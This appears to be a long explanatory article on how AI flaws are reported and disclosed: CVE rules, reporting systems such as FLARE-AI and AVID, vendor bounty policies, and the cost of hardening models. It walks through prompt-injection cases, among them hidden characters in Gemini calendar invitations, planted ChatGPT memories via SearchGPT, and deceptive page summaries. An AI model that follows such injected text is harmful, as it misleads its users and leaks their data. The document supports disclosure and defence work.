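The panel addresses a weakness in the CVE process, where a vendor's denial can leave an unpublished flaw in dispute indefinitely. The model card would also address a complaint from the CVE Program's AI working group that AI companies seldom specify what their models will refuse to do. But the vendor writes the card and can exclude problems that it does not intend to fix, or cannot fix, within a year. One sample exclusion in the proposal describes a language model with no protections and puts prompt injections out of scope. Such a card warns customers, but it also gives the vendor grounds to reject every report of a prompt injection.

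Cattell and colleagues partly deal with this through a "common use" clause. If enough people use a general-purpose model for something its card does not mention, the vendor would have to add that use, and people could then report flaws in it. They do not specify how many users would be enough. An average error rate can also hide a serious attack. Someone who can reliably get one malicious program past the detector may ruin a customer without pushing the yearly miss rate above one in ten. The panel would need to treat a repeatable attack differently from an ordinary error, even when the miss rate stays within the limit the vendor promised.

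### Passing a flaw to every affected vendor

Someone reporting a jailbreak that works on several companies' models must fill out a different form for each company. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. The number of required fields ranged from 4 on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to as many as 20 at CISA, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. The researchers found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

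One such system is FLARE-AI, a reporting platform that now sends reports to CERT/CC. Its definition of a flaw closely follows the part of the CVE definition about violating a policy, but the policy can concern safety or other undesirable effects as well as security.

On the form, reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the reporter is referred to the appropriate authorities and cannot continue, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the answers determine the next questions, which cover the affected system, the type of flaw, the attacker's tactics, the harm and any policy that the behavior may violate. Six fields are required, and a detailed report can have up to 30.

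Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need to know the model's version, the user's location and how the user accessed the model. Claude, for instance, is available on Anthropic's website, through a programming interface and inside other companies' products, and a flaw may appear in only one of these. Most existing forms have a field for the model's name and an open text box for the rest.

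The reporter can download the finished report or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies, coordinators and databases. When the reporter tags a model, the software adds the model's developer and other relevant recipients to the distribution list. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement in which recipients subscribe to tags. Meta might subscribe to reports about Llama 3.3, and a government agency to all reports of flaws that affect cybersecurity. Reports could then reach an organization the reporter had never considered.

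Neither arrangement reveals which untested models share a flaw. Somebody has to test them, and a coordinator such as CERT/CC can help with that in ways a form cannot. Flaws that spread when developers adapt a published model are also difficult, and Longpre and colleagues leave them for future work. The backdoored model with thousands of descendants is therefore as much of a problem for a separate system as for the CVE counting rules.

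Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and had security researchers test prototypes using flaws the researchers had found earlier. They have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. FLARE-AI also stores no reports centrally, so the public learns of a flaw only if the reporter or a recipient publishes it.

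### Publishing prompt injections openly

Bargury objects to secrecy more than to the choice of database. He argues in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* that private reporting makes sense when a vendor can fix the flaw, but that nobody can fix prompt injection. A vendor can block one hostile prompt, but researchers will find another, often on the same day. Calling the first one "fixed" gives customers a false sense of security.

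He regards susceptibility to prompt injection as the result of a design choice, since an agent that can do more for its user can also do more for an attacker who takes control of it. Customers need vivid examples to judge whether a vendor has balanced capability and security well, and vendors are unlikely to hold back powerful features without public pressure. He therefore compares injections to malware, an inherent risk of general-purpose computers. Security companies share new malware, or at least its hash (a short fingerprint of the file), as soon as possible instead of reporting each sample privately to Microsoft or Apple. Nobody claims that a virus is "fixed" once its hash is on a blocklist.

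Publishing a working prompt also gives it to attackers. Users of a hosted assistant cannot repair it themselves, and their only protection may be to disconnect their mailbox or stop using the product. The comparison with malware understates the risk. Malware that defenders share is often already in criminal use, whereas a researcher may publish an injection that no attacker has tried. Defenders can also share the hash of a malicious file, which lets a scanner recognize the file without containing the program. The hash of a prompt would match only its exact wording, which an attacker can easily change, so it would be of little use unless defenders shared the prompt itself.

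Bargury's argument is stronger if attackers can quickly write an equivalent prompt themselves, because secrecy then protects almost nobody. His evidence that they can is the experience of AI security researchers, and he gives no figures. The claim probably holds for an assistant with a weak filter, but less well for one that resists most attempts.

Bargury allows for private disclosure when the flaw is in an agent's architecture. The open connection in Rehberger's attack on Claude was such a flaw, so it was reasonable to report it privately first. But a working demonstration usually reveals both the prompt and the route by which the data leaves. A researcher who followed his advice carefully would report the route, wait for the vendor to close it, and then publish the prompt. This is close to ordinary coordinated disclosure, except that it doesn't imply the vendor has fixed prompt injection.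 Rehberger's case also supports Bargury's point about pressure, since Anthropic reopened the report only after Rehberger published.

### The databases that exist now

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) belongs to the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, an American non-profit. The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards.

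| System | What it records | Size and latest known update | Who uses it or contributes to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVID | Failures of general-purpose AI systems, with evidence | More than 670 report numbers for 2026 by late March 2026 | Contributors include Wiz, Mindgard and The Browser Company |
| AI Incident Database | Harms and near harms from AI in use | Incident numbers up to 1828 by mid-November 2026 | Journalists and researchers who track trends |
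| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards reported in the news | About 19,565 entries by early December 2026 | The OECD intends it for showing patterns of risk |
| FLARE-AI | No central record; it passes reports on | Introduced in 2026 | Recipients include developers, coordinators and databases |

AVID and the CVE program count flaws differently, so their sizes are not comparable. AVID's first 58 reports for 2026 all concern flaws that already had CVE identifiers, and the next 66 concern jailbreaks and prompt injections. Hundreds more are results from garak, a tool that tests language models automatically, including 88 for a single model, Liquid AI's LFM2-24B-A2B. If CNAs counted flaws this way, a few hundred new models a year would add tens of thousands of identifiers to a program that already struggles with its workload.

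AVID classifies those 88 reports as "measurements", meaning that they include data and a metric, which CVE Records lack. A customer choosing between two models that are both open to prompt injection could use such figures to see which one resists it better, if both were tested the same way. According to AVID's own comparison, it also covers unintentional failures, unlike MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of deliberate attacks on AI.

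A separate database can collect evidence of AI flaws while people still disagree about definitions, but its editors have to decide what counts. AVID distinguishes a report, which covers one occurrence, from a vulnerability, which covers a recurring type of failure. Majumdar explains in *What's New in AVID* that the database will add no new vulnerabilities for now because people in the field have not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. The relaunch added 277 reports, and AVID plans further releases every one or two weeks.

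The AI Incident Database has a wider audience and is less suited to a security team's needs. Booth (2026) used its figures in TIME to show that reported incidents were rising, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) charts them using data from the AI Index, a yearly report. These counts can mislead because editors sometimes work through older events in batches. Atherton (2026) counts 148 new incident numbers from May to July 2026 and notes that some came from catching up on past reporting.

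Recent entries include a self-driving bus that hit a stone wall in Japan and a fake video of a Slovenian surgeon advertising a parasite remedy. Incident 1828 is closer to computer security. During a test by the firm Trajectory Labs, AI agents tried to exploit the website of the research organization Epoch AI. Epoch AI did not name the models in its account because it had not independently verified which ones were involved. The entry is a useful record, but a company that uses AI agents cannot tell from it whether its own are affected.

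### What a new list would lack

The main objection to a separate system is that companies already have scanners that look up CVE identifiers, and contracts and repair deadlines that refer to them. An entry in AVID triggers none of these by default. Cattell and colleagues describe how a standard naming scheme for products, the CWE catalog and the CVSS severity score support a CVE Record. Machine learning has no agreed equivalent of the naming scheme or the CWE catalog, so the maintainers of a new list would have to build both before a scanner could use it reliably.

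Supporters of a separate system point out that CVE also began without a standard naming scheme for products, a catalog of weakness types or a severity score, which followed formally only in the mid-2000s. A new list could develop in the same way, but its maintainers would have to persuade toolmakers to support a second identifier when most of their customers already rely on CVE. Progress so far has been slow for anyone who needs a warning now. AVID launched more than three years before its relaunch and still has no settled definition of its central term.

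Some legal duties would be easier to extend to AI flaws. Cattell and colleagues list American and European rules that require agencies, operators of critical infrastructure or software makers to have a process for disclosing vulnerabilities. A government could widen such a process to cover AI flaws without giving each one a CVE identifier. Dempsey and Grotto want new AI governance structures to include cybersecurity explicitly, so that the two do not develop separately.

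The systems can also share identifiers. GCVE lists each CVE Record under a second number that repeats the CVE year and serial number, and AVID puts CVE identifiers in the titles of its reports. FLARE-AI produces reports that security teams can use with CVE and CWE. A prompt injection that leaks someone's mail could then have both a CVE identifier and an AVID report with test results, while a biased hiring model would have only an AVID report. Such links greatly weaken the objection, because nobody has to give up the scanners to gain the broader record.

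There is still a strong objection to a separate list that replaces CVE for all model flaws, because vendors could conveniently send it security reports they did not want to assign CVE identifiers. For example, a separate safety list would have made Anthropic's first response to Rehberger look more reasonable. A reporter who can send the same report to the vendor, CERT/CC and a public database at once depends less on how the vendor categorizes it.

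## What vendors say when they decline to fix a report

People often use "refused to fix" to describe four different outcomes. The vendor may deny that the behavior is a vulnerability. It may say only that the report falls outside its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. It may never reply. Or it may agree that the flaw is real and decide to accept the risk, which is the only case in which it has said that it will leave a real flaw in place.

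### What each answer concedes

The assistant in the earlier example leaks a user's private data when it summarizes a stranger's document. If the vendor replies that the assistant worked as intended, the finder has to show that the leak broke a security policy. Better evidence of harm might change the vendor's mind. If it doesn't, the two sides have a dispute under the CVE rules.

When a vendor accepts the risk of a reported flaw, the finder no longer has to prove that the flaw is real. The vendor also has little reason to withhold a CVE identifier, because CNAs should assign identifiers whether or not a fix exists. But the vendor weighs the risk across all its customers, and a hospital that has connected the vendor's assistant to patients' e-mail may weigh it differently, which it can do only if someone tells it about the flaw.

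A bounty program's scope determines which reports the vendor pays for. A vendor can decline to pay for a report and still fix the flaw, or pay for it and never assign a CVE identifier. A reply of "out of scope" therefore doesn't show whether the vendor thinks the flaw is real, unless the vendor explains why it excludes that kind of report.

Silence is the hardest response to act on, because the finder can't tell whether the vendor is working on a fix, disagrees with the report, or has lost it. The CVE rules set no deadline that would end the wait for a private report.

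Google's "abuse risk" category combines a denial with an accepted risk. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way, and contrast it with a security vulnerability, "where an identified loophole requires a fix". Google considers abuse risks "often inherent to product features", so it usually keeps the feature and adds protections against large-scale exploitation. The CVE definition does not distinguish abuse risks from vulnerabilities, so some of Google's abuse risks could qualify for CVE identifiers.

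### What 264 vendors put in their policies

The broadest evidence on which reports vendors accept or decline comes from a University of Edinburgh study, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025). The researchers took 264 AI companies from the research firm Gartner's product lists in nine categories. For each company, they searched the large bounty platforms, the standard file in which websites list a security contact, and the company's own site for instructions on reporting flaws.

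The researchers looked for policies at 264 companies and found 168, some of which were only an e-mail address with a few lines of text. They found no reporting channel at the other 96. About 40% of the 264 companies offered rewards, and another 16% accepted reports without paying for them.

Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Piao and colleagues divided the relevant text into 422 passages and labeled each by theme. Two of them first labeled the same 100 passages independently to check that they applied the labels consistently. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). One researcher then labeled the rest.

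From these passages they extracted 140 mentions of specific flaws, 94 in scope and 46 out of scope. The main types were:

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial example | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
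| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The counts are safer to use than the paper's percentages, because the paper lists the acceptance rate for hallucinations as 17% in one place and 14% in another. The counts are also small. Prompt injection appears only 14 times, so most of the 48 policies do not address it directly. The row for harmful or insecure output is hard to interpret because it combines offensive text with output that creates a security problem in other software.

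Vendors were most willing to accept a flaw when their policies described it by its result. Piao and colleagues grouped the 32 entries that named a broken security goal, such as access to another customer's data, without naming the attack. Vendors accepted 29 of them. This supports Thacker's advice to title a report after what the attacker achieved, especially when the vendor excludes prompt injection by name.

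Model extraction and jailbreaks both exploit a model through its inputs and outputs, but vendors treat them very differently. Piao and colleagues suggest that vendors accept reports of extraction because it threatens their intellectual property. Google, for example, notes in its policy that a model's architecture and weights can be sensitive property. A jailbreak usually harms the vendor less directly. This difference in treatment doesn't show that extraction is more clearly a vulnerability.

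Piao and colleagues found only seven companies whose policies rejected AI reports altogether. They put 103 companies in a "restrictive" group, but the other 96 were the companies with no reporting channel. One of the seven, the bank Nubank, described its exclusion as temporary. Tripadvisor had excluded attacks on its AI systems since December 2018, the earliest mention of AI that the researchers found in any policy.

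Another 115 companies accepted reports but didn't address AI flaws in their policies. The maker of the coding tool Cursor was one of them, yet it had patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through a prompt injection. Researchers therefore can't assume that a vendor will reject a flaw because its policy doesn't mention it. A study of policies also can't show how vendors handle the reports they get, especially in private programs, which Piao and colleagues could not examine.

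Vendors that addressed AI also tended to be clearer about the process. About 65% of their policies included a commitment on response time or a similar service commitment, compared with 31% of policies that didn't address AI. Some protection from legal action for people who report vulnerabilities appeared in 67% of their policies, compared with 18% of the others. The researchers don't claim that addressing AI causes vendors to offer these terms. Large companies with experienced security teams are likely to address AI and offer the terms as well.

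A report about an application may concern a flaw in a model that the application's maker bought from someone else. Piao and colleagues recommend that the maker either forward such reports to the model's developer or disclose which models it uses and where to report flaws in them. If the maker does neither, it can truthfully say that it cannot fix the flaw, but the finder still won't know whom to contact.

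### The reasons vendors give

Piao and colleagues also counted the reasons vendors gave for putting AI flaws out of scope.

| Stated reason | Vendors | Example from a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Too little demonstrated impact | 8 | Asana: "no measurable security impact" |
| Expected behavior of the model | 7 | Skyscanner: "acceptable behavior from LLM models" |
| Not reproducible | 5 | Meta: "cannot consistently be reproduced" |
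| Low risk | 4 | GitHub: "accept the low risk as a security/usability trade-off" |
| No patch possible | 2 | OpenAI: "cannot be fixed directly" |

The two most common reasons amount to denying that there is a vulnerability. Vendors much less often said they were leaving a vulnerability unfixed because the risk was low or there was no patch. GitHub's explanation is the only one quoted here that mentions usability. GitHub is one of four vendors in the second-smallest group, and the researchers don't report how many of the other three also had usability in mind.

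Most vendors have not said that they decline these reports because a fix would make the product less useful, though that trade-off may still influence them. A company that calls a behavior "expected" may have chosen it because customers wanted it, as when an assistant follows instructions in a document that its user asked it to act on. A vendor that declines a report for this reason could say so, and outsiders could then check whether a safer design would make the product less useful.

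The claim that a flaw has little impact is easier to test, because a researcher can answer it by showing that an attack reaches another person's data. Priceline, for example, reviews AI flaws case by case and rewards those that someone can exploit "in a meaningful way". Five of the nine vendors that Piao and colleagues considered most supportive of AI reports treat an otherwise excluded flaw as in scope if the researcher demonstrates harm.

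Reproducibility is a harder standard to meet for a language model than for ordinary software. The model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can leak data on one attempt and fail on the next. A vendor that tries the reported prompt twice and sees no leak may conclude in good faith that the attack doesn't work.

### What Google and OpenAI have changed since August 2025

Google announced a separate reward program for AI flaws in October 2025, after Piao and colleagues' data end in August. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google combined its rewards for abuse and security issues into a single table. It had begun paying for AI flaws under its abuse program in 2023 and had since paid more than $430,000. Google admitted that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear" under the old arrangement, according to TechRadar's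 *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

Google's new program has eight categories. The most serious covers attacks that change a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact". Press accounts differ on whether the program covers prompt injection. SecurityWeek lists it as out of scope, along with jailbreaks and alignment issues, while TechRadar includes it among the flaws covered. Both can be right if Google pays for a prompt injection report only when the attacker can use the injection to do harm, such as stealing a user's data. That reading would fit the wording of the top category, which focuses on an attack's effects.

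Google still wants to hear about the content problems it excludes, but it does not think a reward program suits them. It had explained its position on jailbreaks earlier, in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes the harm to others hard to assess. Google also pays the first person to report a flaw, and it found it hard to tell when two jailbreaks were the same. That difficulty makes it hard to award payments fairly, but it has no bearing on whether a jailbreak is dangerous or whether Google should fix it.

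In August 2025, OpenAI directed reports about its models' behavior to a separate channel without rewards, and argued that such issues were "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". On March 25, 2026, it opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for risks that do not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). The new program covers prompt injections in which a stranger's text takes over a user's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful. OpenAI's security and safety teams can pass reports between their two programs, so choosing the wrong one should not by itself get a report closed.

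The attack must work at least 50% of the time. A threshold like this spares OpenAI from chasing accidents, but it is a poor measure of danger. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p each time, and n people ask their assistants to read the page that contains it. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one person is harmed is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that works only 10% of the time has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once on a page that 20 people read, yet it falls well short of OpenAI's 50% threshold. Test results are also unreliable near the threshold, because an attack that works half the time will succeed fewer than five times in ten tries in about 38% of tests. OpenAI does not specify how many tries a report needs.

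OpenAI may pay bounties for flaws outside its listed categories if they open a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition makes payment depend on whether OpenAI can identify a repair. That is reasonable for a bounty, which is meant to get flaws fixed, but a flaw can exist even if OpenAI can't identify a repair.

Jailbreaks remain outside OpenAI's public program, though the company pays for some of them privately. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened for applications in April 2026, offers $25,000 for one prompt that gets the model to answer all five of the program's biological safety questions. Only vetted applicants can take part, and a non-disclosure agreement covers everything they find. OpenAI evidently regards such a jailbreak as serious, so excluding jailbreaks from its public program doesn't mean it considers them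 harmless. Secrecy makes sense for a prompt that could help someone make a biological weapon, but customers will not learn from this program whether their version of the model is vulnerable to the attack.

As of August 2025, Anthropic invited reports on any safety concern about Claude and had expanded its bounty program to improve its safeguards. It described jailbreaks as getting around a model's "built-in security measures and ethical guidelines", so it treated them as failures of a protection rather than normal use. Two months later, it classified Rehberger's report of a data leak as a safety issue and closed it, then reversed the decision. Evidently, a welcoming policy doesn't guarantee that the first person to read a report will classify it correctly.

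Microsoft revised its AI rules more often than any other vendor in the study, mostly to adjust its rewards and how it evaluates reports. It published a separate severity table for AI flaws and defined types of attack, including inputs that reliably produce a "highly unexpected output" from a model. Piao and colleagues placed GitHub, which Microsoft owns, with the vendors that accept AI reports only through an alternative channel and pay nothing for them, so the two could have responded differently to the same finding.

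### Three reports that became public

Each of the following three cases became public because a security company was dissatisfied with the vendor's response. Researchers have less reason to write about a flaw that a vendor quietly fixed, and security companies gain attention from reports that went badly. The cases can therefore illustrate how vendors respond, but not how often they refuse.

Google has published one of the few relevant figures. It received over 140 reports in the first year of its AI rewards program, and about one in six led to a mitigation, a share similar to that in its wider program. Not all the rest were refusals, since any bounty program receives duplicates and mistaken reports. This similarity suggests that Google was not unusually dismissive of AI flaws, at least among reports submitted under rules that already excluded jailbreaks.

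**Hidden text in Gemini.** In 2025 Viktor Markopoulos of the security firm FireTail tested several assistants with characters that computers can read but people can't see on the screen. vict0ni's *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini* describes a calendar invitation containing such characters. The invitation looked ordinary in the calendar, but Gemini, Google's assistant, also read the hidden text. The sender could make Gemini give a false name for the meeting's organizer, a false description and a different link, even before the user accepted the invitation.

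FireTail reported a Gemini vulnerability to Google on September 18, 2025. According to Cyber Security News, Google replied with "no action", and FireTail then published its findings. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google as saying the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning that it works by tricking a person. Android Authority reported on October 8 that Google had placed the responsibility on the user.

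Google said the flaw is not a security bug because its impact is limited. This argument has some force, since a false organizer's name does no damage until somebody believes it, and anyone who opened the calendar would see the real details. But people use an assistant so that they don't have to open the calendar. The sender's invitation causes Gemini to misreport the organizer, and the user has no reason to suspect that Gemini's account differs from what the calendar shows. A CNA could reasonably find that this violates an implicit policy, since users presumably expect the assistant to report correctly who invited them.

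The flaw also appears to have a simple fix. FireTail found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude seemed to remove the hidden characters, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek did not. A vendor can remove the characters before the text reaches the model, without retraining it. Google argued that acting on the report would not make its users safer, presumably because attackers have many other ways to deceive people. It did not claim that a fix was impossible. FireTail has since built a tool that detects such characters in the logs of AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in people taking the danger seriously.

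The security company Tenable found a way to plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, where the assistant keeps facts about a user between conversations. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* explains that ChatGPT uses a second model, SearchGPT, to read web pages. SearchGPT has no access to the user's memories, which should keep a hostile page from reaching them. But text on a page could make SearchGPT include instructions in its output, which ChatGPT then read and followed. An attacker could add false memories or extract real ones by leaving a comment on a popular site and waiting for someone to ask for a summary.

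Tenable first asked OpenAI for a security contact on December 23, 2024. An automatic reply directed Tenable to OpenAI's page on Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounty programs. When Tenable said it could not use that platform, OpenAI replied on December 30 that taking part in the bounty program "is the only way for us to assist you". Later that day, an OpenAI staff member told Tenable that it already had the correct address, and Tenable sent the full report.

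OpenAI added another person to the conversation on January 3, 2025. Tenable's timeline lists no further response from OpenAI. Tenable asked for updates six times between January 12 and March 16, then published an advisory in which it rated the flaw medium severity and said OpenAI had not yet deployed a solution.

OpenAI never told Tenable that the flaw was acceptable or that ChatGPT had worked as designed, and it may have been working on a repair. But Tenable's messages went unanswered for ten weeks, which looks much like a refusal from the outside, and users had no warning during that time. Part of the problem was that OpenAI insisted on using Bugcrowd. OpenAI's security contact file now lists an e-mail address as well. If that address was listed in 2024, using it would have saved Tenable a week of correspondence.

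The advisory also shows why "the model can't be fixed" would have been an incomplete answer. OpenAI had built a barrier between hostile pages and private data, but the attack got around it because ChatGPT treated SearchGPT's output as trustworthy. Although SearchGPT would remain just as easy to deceive, OpenAI could restrict what that output can trigger, for example by requiring the user's consent before ChatGPT saves a memory while browsing.

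**Page summaries in ChatGPT.** The third report received several labels in three days. The security company Permiso found that text on a web page could control part of ChatGPT's summary of that page. Permiso's *ChatGPhish* describes summaries that ended with a fake security alert and a link the attacker chose. ChatGPT displayed the link as if it were its own. It also automatically loaded images from the attacker's server, which revealed the user's IP address, some browser details, and when the user read the summary. An image could be a QR code, which the victim would scan with a phone, where the desktop browser's warnings don't apply.

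Permiso submitted its report through Bugcrowd on April 29, 2026. The next day, OpenAI marked it "Not Reproducible" because the instructions lacked detail. Permiso sent a fuller version on May 1, which OpenAI first classified as "Not Applicable" and later as a duplicate of an earlier report. Permiso followed up on May 7 about the wider impact and published its research on May 29. Its timeline includes no fix or explanation from OpenAI.

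None of these labels means "won't fix". With "Not Reproducible", OpenAI was asking for better evidence, which Permiso supplied. "Not Applicable" comes closest to a denial, but OpenAI replaced it. With "Duplicate", OpenAI acknowledged that someone had already reported the same problem, but didn't say whether it agreed with the earlier report or planned to act on it. Only OpenAI and the earlier reporter know, and a finder like Permiso can't check.

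The duplicate label may also have been too broad. OpenAI could stop ChatGPT from loading outside images without fixing the deceptive links, or label links by source without blocking the images. Under the CVE test for counting flaws, these would normally be separate vulnerabilities. If the earlier report covered only the images, Permiso's finding about links was new. However, Permiso had reported both problems together, which made it easier to treat them as one. Thacker's complaint about lost bounties concerns this kind of grouping.

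It is also unclear whether the finding qualified for the Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI had opened five weeks earlier. OpenAI's examples of covered products are its browser and its ChatGPT agent, which can take actions for the user, whereas Permiso's attack changed only what a summary displayed. An IP address may not count as sensitive information under the program's terms. A researcher reading those terms could expect a reward if the same page made an agent send an e-mail, but not if it persuaded the user to click a link.

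## Whether hardening a model makes it less useful

Permiso reported an image leak in ChatGPT that OpenAI could close by blocking all outside images, but then users would see no pictures in summaries. Many repairs have similar side effects. A system is robust if it keeps behaving correctly when its input is hostile, and responsive if it readily acts on legitimate input. When GitHub accepts certain AI flaws as a "security/usability trade-off", it assumes that making a system more robust makes it less responsive.

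How much responsiveness a system loses depends on the repair. Few people would notice if Google removed hidden characters from calendar invitations or if Anthropic restricted uploads to the user's own account. A system can lose more when its developer retrains the model to resist attacks, adds a filter, or stops an agent from changing its plans after reading a stranger's text.

### Adversarial training

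Ordinary training makes a model's average error small on the examples as they are. Adversarial training makes it small on the worst version of each example that an attacker could produce within a set limit. In the notation used earlier, the objective is

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here E is the average over examples, and ε is the largest change δ that the attacker may make. The training program first searches for the change that does the most damage to the current model. It then adjusts θ to reduce the error on the altered input, and repeats the process many times. If the search takes ten steps, each adjustment of θ needs about eleven passes through the network instead of one. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, add that the method may need more training data.

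"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" uses an artificial task to explain why hardening a model can lower its accuracy on ordinary inputs. A program must guess whether y is +1 or −1. It sees one strong clue that matches y 95% of the time, and d weak clues. Each weak clue is a random number with a mean of ηy and a standard deviation of 1, where η is tiny. A single weak clue is almost useless, but the average of all of them has a standard deviation of only 1/√d. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, that average is centered three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so a program that relies on it guesses right about 99.9% of the time.

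Suppose an attacker can shift every clue by 0.06. If y is +1, the attacker can lower the mean of the weak clues from 0.03 to −0.03, and the program is then wrong about 99.9% of the time. A shift of 0.06 can't turn the strong clue from +1 into −1, so a program that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time, with or without an attacker. Adversarial training favors that program, even though it is almost five points less accurate when there is no attacker.

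Tsipras and colleagues proved that any program for this task with an error rate of e on ordinary inputs can be right under attack at most 19e of the time. A program that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs is therefore at most 19% accurate under attack, however clever its design and however much data the developer collects.

The proof applies to a task built so that no program can be both highly accurate and robust. Real tasks may not have this conflict, since people recognize a stop sign with or without stickers. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) studied a simpler mathematical problem that had a perfect and robust solution. They found that training on altered examples could still increase error on ordinary ones, but that a method called robust self-training avoided this. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard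 collection of small pictures, combining that method with adversarial training reduced error on both ordinary and altered pictures.

The loss is still common in practice. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers 186 hardened image classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking, and compares nearly all of them with ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

| Pictures and attacker's limit | Hardened models | Ordinary pictures classified correctly | Attacked pictures classified correctly | Average loss against a similar ordinary model |
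|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, up to 8/255 per color value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, a limit on the combined change | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, up to 8/255 per color value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, up to 4/255 per color value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

A limit of 8/255 means the attacker may change each color value, which runs from 0 to 255, by up to 8. CIFAR-10 has 10 categories, CIFAR-100 has 100, and ImageNet has 1,000.

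About half of the comparisons use a stand-in for the ordinary model, because nobody had published the accuracy of one with exactly the same design. When Bunzel counts only exact matches, the average losses range from 4 to 14 points. Only two hardened models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives similar accuracies for RobustBench's ImageNet models. Eleven of them classified 70% to 79% of ordinary pictures correctly and 39% to 54% of attacked ones.

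The newest model in Bunzel's comparison dates from 2024, so the current loss may be smaller. *Robust Alignment* (2026) presents training methods that raise both ordinary and robust accuracy compared with older forms of adversarial training, but it doesn't show that a hardened model can now match an undefended one.

By Bunzel's figures, hardening an ImageNet model raises its error rate on ordinary pictures from about 18% to 27%. Even the most robust ImageNet model in the ranking misclassifies 38% of attacked pictures.

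Whether hardening is worthwhile depends on how many attacks the customer expects and how much harm each one does. Suppose an undefended ImageNet model gets every attacked picture wrong. The average hardened model loses 8.5 points of accuracy on ordinary pictures and gains 46.7 on attacked ones, so it makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 15% of pictures are attacked. If a mistake on an attacked picture does 100 times as much harm as one on an ordinary picture, the threshold falls to about one picture in 550. The owner of a guarded warehouse might accept the loss of ordinary accuracy, but someone sorting holiday photographs would not. A company that publishes one model for both customers can't choose the right balance for each of them.

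### Filters and trained refusals

A vendor can also leave the model unchanged and put a filter around it. The filter makes the product less useful whenever it blocks a legitimate request. Even an accurate filter can do this often, because nearly all requests are legitimate.

Suppose an assistant receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are hostile. A filter stops 95% of the hostile requests and wrongly refuses 0.4% of the rest. It blocks 950 attacks and 3,996 legitimate requests, so about four out of five refusals are mistakes. Raising the detection rate to 99% would stop only 40 more attacks, while lowering the wrong-refusal rate to 0.05% would spare about 3,500 legitimate requests.

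Anthropic's first published results were close to the rates in this example. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one language model to screen prompts and another to screen Claude's answers as it produced them. They generated the training examples from a written list of forbidden and permitted topics. The permitted topics, such as high-school chemistry, help the filters avoid refusing too much. In automated tests on chemical weapons, the system with filters refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds not used in training, compared with 14% for Claude without them.

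The filters increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Some of the additional refusals may have been correct, so wrong refusals rose by at most 0.38 percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues had first built a stricter prototype. Paid testers spent thousands of hours attacking it without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in a field. But the prototype refused far more requests than the later version, so Anthropic had to make it less strict to produce a usable product.

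Better engineering has since greatly reduced the compute these filters need. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the separate filters with one that reads the answer together with the prompt, because an answer can look harmless on its own. This caught more attacks but took more compute. They then had a smaller filter check everything and pass only suspicious conversations to a larger one. In the final system, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes while it writes. The probe adds almost no compute and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger filter.

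| System | Computing cost relative to the older filters | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older type, with separate filters for prompts and answers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% |
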